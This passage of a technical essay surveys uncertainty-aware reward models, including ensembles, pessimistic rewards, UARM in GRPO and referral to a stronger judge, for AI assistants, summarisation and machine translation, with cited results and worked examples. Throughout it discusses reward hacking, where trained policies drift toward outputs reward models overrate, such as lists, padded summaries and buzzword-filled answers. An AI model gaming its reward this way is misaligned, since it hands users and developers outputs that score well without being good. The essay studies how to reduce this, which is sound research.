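Developers may still choose to be cautious about differences in taste. In a medicine leaflet, a wording that one reader in five misunderstands may be unacceptable however much the others like it. A risk-sensitive reward suits this case because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. One version averages only the worst outcomes, such as the lowest fifth of scores, which for the freer translation would be 0.44. Whether to use such a reward depends on how much harm a bad reading would do, which the spread of scores doesn't measure.

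An unstated audience causes a different problem. The *tu* and *vous* versions of "I am glad that you agree" average 0.65 and 0.70 when the reader is equally likely to be a friend or a business partner. Suppose a third version, *Cet accord me réjouit*, avoids the pronoun and scores 0.65 with both readers. With the earlier variances and a $\beta$ of 0.25, the pessimistic scores are about 0.51 for *tu*, 0.60 for *vous* and 0.63 for the third version. Choosing the highest pessimistic score therefore gives the stiff third version, which scores 0.65, although asking who the reader is would allow one that scores 0.90.

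Existing methods don't always make these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues describe Bayesian reward models that penalise model uncertainty, but also a reward model that predicts the ambiguity in human ratings as a variance and penalises that. The second method risks favouring bland translations.

### Ensembles for assistants and summaries

Most of the evidence on pessimistic rewards comes from AI assistants and summarisation. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to label pairs of assistants' answers. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

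In one test, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. As the number of candidates grew, however, true quality eventually fell under the mean but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of its improvement.

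The variance among the five models rose about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. This fits the theory that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers that some of the models overrate. But the true reward in these experiments was a neural network, which may have been easier for the ensemble to predict than human judgement.

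Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found less benefit from caution. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. They used these to pick the best of several candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model to estimate how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum score generally did worse than the other rules. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging different models, with little sign that penalising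 their disagreement added to it.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members had the same error. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty on differences between their scores would have had little effect.

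*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble of reward models converges on the best policy for their average reward. This is the policy people want only if the reward models' errors cancel out. If every reward model overrates lists, adding more like them makes the policy converge on lists.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles need extra memory and computation, even when each member is only a small adapter on a shared model. This encourages developers to build ensembles whose members have much in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less memory and computation because the members share a language model and differ only in a final linear layer. It uses the minimum of the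 members' scores, which did better than the mean in its experiments but not in those of Eisenstein and colleagues. Members this similar probably share more errors, since even separately fine-tuned models overrated the same outputs when they had the same pretraining.

### Uncertainty inside GRPO

UARM, a method Pan and colleagues designed for GRPO, uses uncertainty to change the size of each training step instead of lowering the reward. The reward model outputs a set of quantiles and uses the median as the reward $r_i$. Conformal calibration determines how wide an interval each answer needs, and UARM converts that width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$.

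GRPO scales rewards by their spread within a group of answers. UARM first subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance, which leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, $\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2$. If $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, each answer then receives the advantage

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

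A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. In a group of four answers with a mean score of 9, a good answer scores 8 and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the others, UARM reduces the wordy answer's advantage to about 0.40. But it still subtracts the distorted mean of 9, so the good answer's advantage falls to about −0.22 and training still discourages it.

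UARM also isn't pessimistic in the earlier sense, because it reduces the influence of uncertain answers whether their scores are high or low. An uncertain answer with a low score is therefore discouraged less than under ordinary GRPO. The conversion from interval widths to variances is also questionable. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the centre, but the formula divides the full width by 1.64, which makes the variance four times too large.

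The experiments tested whether UARM can identify reliable scores. On the half of the test answers where each method was most confident, UARM explained 54.3% of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. The figures were 79.4% and 77.0% on UltraFeedback, another collection of rated answers, and 98.5% and 95.5% on a safety dataset. The abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no results from training a policy and leaves fuller tests to future work.

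UARM needs a measure of model uncertainty, because an average score can be reliable even when readers disagree. But its intervals cover individual human ratings, so they also widen when readers' tastes differ. UARM could therefore slow learning from translations that divide readers, even when the reward model estimates their average score accurately.

### What has been tested on translation

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a translation system on a reward adjusted for uncertainty, though one may exist. The rewards in *Translation with Thought* and *Mending the Holes* combine several measures but use each as a single number. The closest evidence comes from reranking, in which a translation system generates many candidates and a metric is used to choose one.

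*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared reranking with reinforcement learning, using ordinary scores for both. The table shows results for English to German with COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, as both the reward and the reranker. BLEURT is another learned metric.

| Method | BLEU | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
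| Reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Best of 100 candidates | 31.5 | 53.8 | 75.9 |

Reranking greatly increased COMET-QE, the score it optimised, while BLEU fell and BLEURT stayed the same, except for English to French, where BLEURT also fell, from 68.1 to 66.2. Reranking took 183 minutes for the German test set, compared with 5 minutes for ordinary translation. The study had no human evaluation, so it can't show how much of the rise in COMET-QE was a real improvement.

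Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had people judge the chosen translations. They generated 128 candidates for each source with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some methods picked the candidate with the best quality-estimation score. Others used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references and picks the one with the highest average score. This accounts for uncertainty about which reference is right, but not for errors in the metric.

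Raters marked MQM errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric generally didn't improve on the system's ordinary output, and sometimes made it significantly worse, even though scores from other learned metrics improved. In one Chinese example, a seller says an item hasn't shipped yet. Choosing with either MetricX or XCOMET gave the same fluent translation, which said the item wasn't in stock and received 10 penalty points for accuracy. Two other metrics gave that translation low scores.

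The method that performed best overall ranked the candidates with each of several metrics, including simple ones based on word overlap, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Its translations were significantly better than ordinary output. Like the ensemble results, this result supports combining metrics that make different mistakes.

Kovacs and colleagues also defined a cautious rule, which chooses the candidate whose worst rank is best, but raters did not evaluate it, so the study doesn't test pessimism. The cautious rule can disagree with averaging the ranks. If four metrics rank one candidate 1st, 1st, 1st and 60th, and another 12th, 15th, 18th and 20th, the average favours the first candidate and the cautious rule favours the second. Whether the cautious choice is better depends on whether the fourth metric's low ranking of the first candidate reflects a real error or only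 an unusual wording.

Reranking by a pessimistic score requires an estimate of model uncertainty, for the same reason that training does. When the purpose of the translation is unknown, reranking separately for each likely audience is better than penalising every translation that suits only one of them. Data uncertainty matters mainly when a client wants to limit the risk of a bad reading, in which case reranking can use the probability that a translation falls below a minimum score.

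### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer can replace an uncertain score with a better one instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a fast model to compare two assistants' answers. The model outputs a preference and a separate uncertainty value, which is higher for pairs less like the training data. When that value exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before answering, makes the comparison instead.

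The researchers refer cases to a stronger judge based on model uncertainty alone. They do this because a preference close to 50% on a familiar kind of pair suggests that people are divided, and the judge may have little to add. On an unfamiliar pair, the judge may have relevant information that the fast model lacks.

The baseline for this method refers about the same number of pairs at random. The first two rows show accuracy on test sets for reward models. The last row shows how often a trained assistant's answers won on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

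| Test | No referral | Share of pairs referred | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Arena-Hard, after training | 28.1% | about 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Referring every pair to the judge would have given 92.3% accuracy on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but referring them was still more accurate than referring random pairs for the same amount of time. On RewardBench, 540 seconds gave 90.6% accuracy with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones.

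The gains after training were small. With 6.4% of pairs referred at random, the assistant won 26.5% of the time, less than with no referral. This may be chance, or it may reflect how the method combines the two sources, since it treats a clear verdict from the judge as nearly certain and so gives it a large influence on training. The study didn't test referral based on data uncertainty, so the argument for using model uncertainty is plausible but unproven.

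Referral depends on the fast model reporting high uncertainty when its scores are unreliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about cheap AI judges, which need well-calibrated uncertainty if it is used to decide when to seek further guidance. MetricX's high scores for Korean output would not trigger a referral if its uncertainty estimate was low. A developer might catch such errors by also referring a random sample of low-uncertainty cases.

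A specialist or a stronger model can judge a translation of an unfamiliar legal phrase, but cases where the translation's purpose is unstated have to go to the client.

### Choosing what to have rated next

A developer can also use uncertainty to choose which outputs people rate when the rating budget is limited, a practice called active learning. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain outputs to human annotators and retraining the reward model on their judgements, but they did not test this. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving had earlier reported negative results with reward-model ensembles, in 2022, and suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

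The value of a new rating depends on how much it would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model has learned from 100 ratings of news and one of a contract, and the variance of its estimate of average quality is about 1 for news and 80 for contracts. With the same rating noise as before, a second contract rating would reduce the contract variance from 80 to 44, while another news rating would reduce the news variance by only about 0.01.

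Choosing which translations to have rated by the total spread of their scores would waste money, because poems that divide readers would stay near the top of the list however many ratings they had already received. Model uncertainty alone isn't enough either, because it may be highest for garbled text that the policy would never write. As with recalibration, the most useful ratings are of translations that the policy is likely to produce and that score highly.

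When the uncertainty is about the specification, the request to raters has to state the translation's purpose. Two ratings of the *tu* version, one with a friend as the reader and one with a business partner, would show that the score depends on the reader, while a hundred ratings with no stated reader might not.
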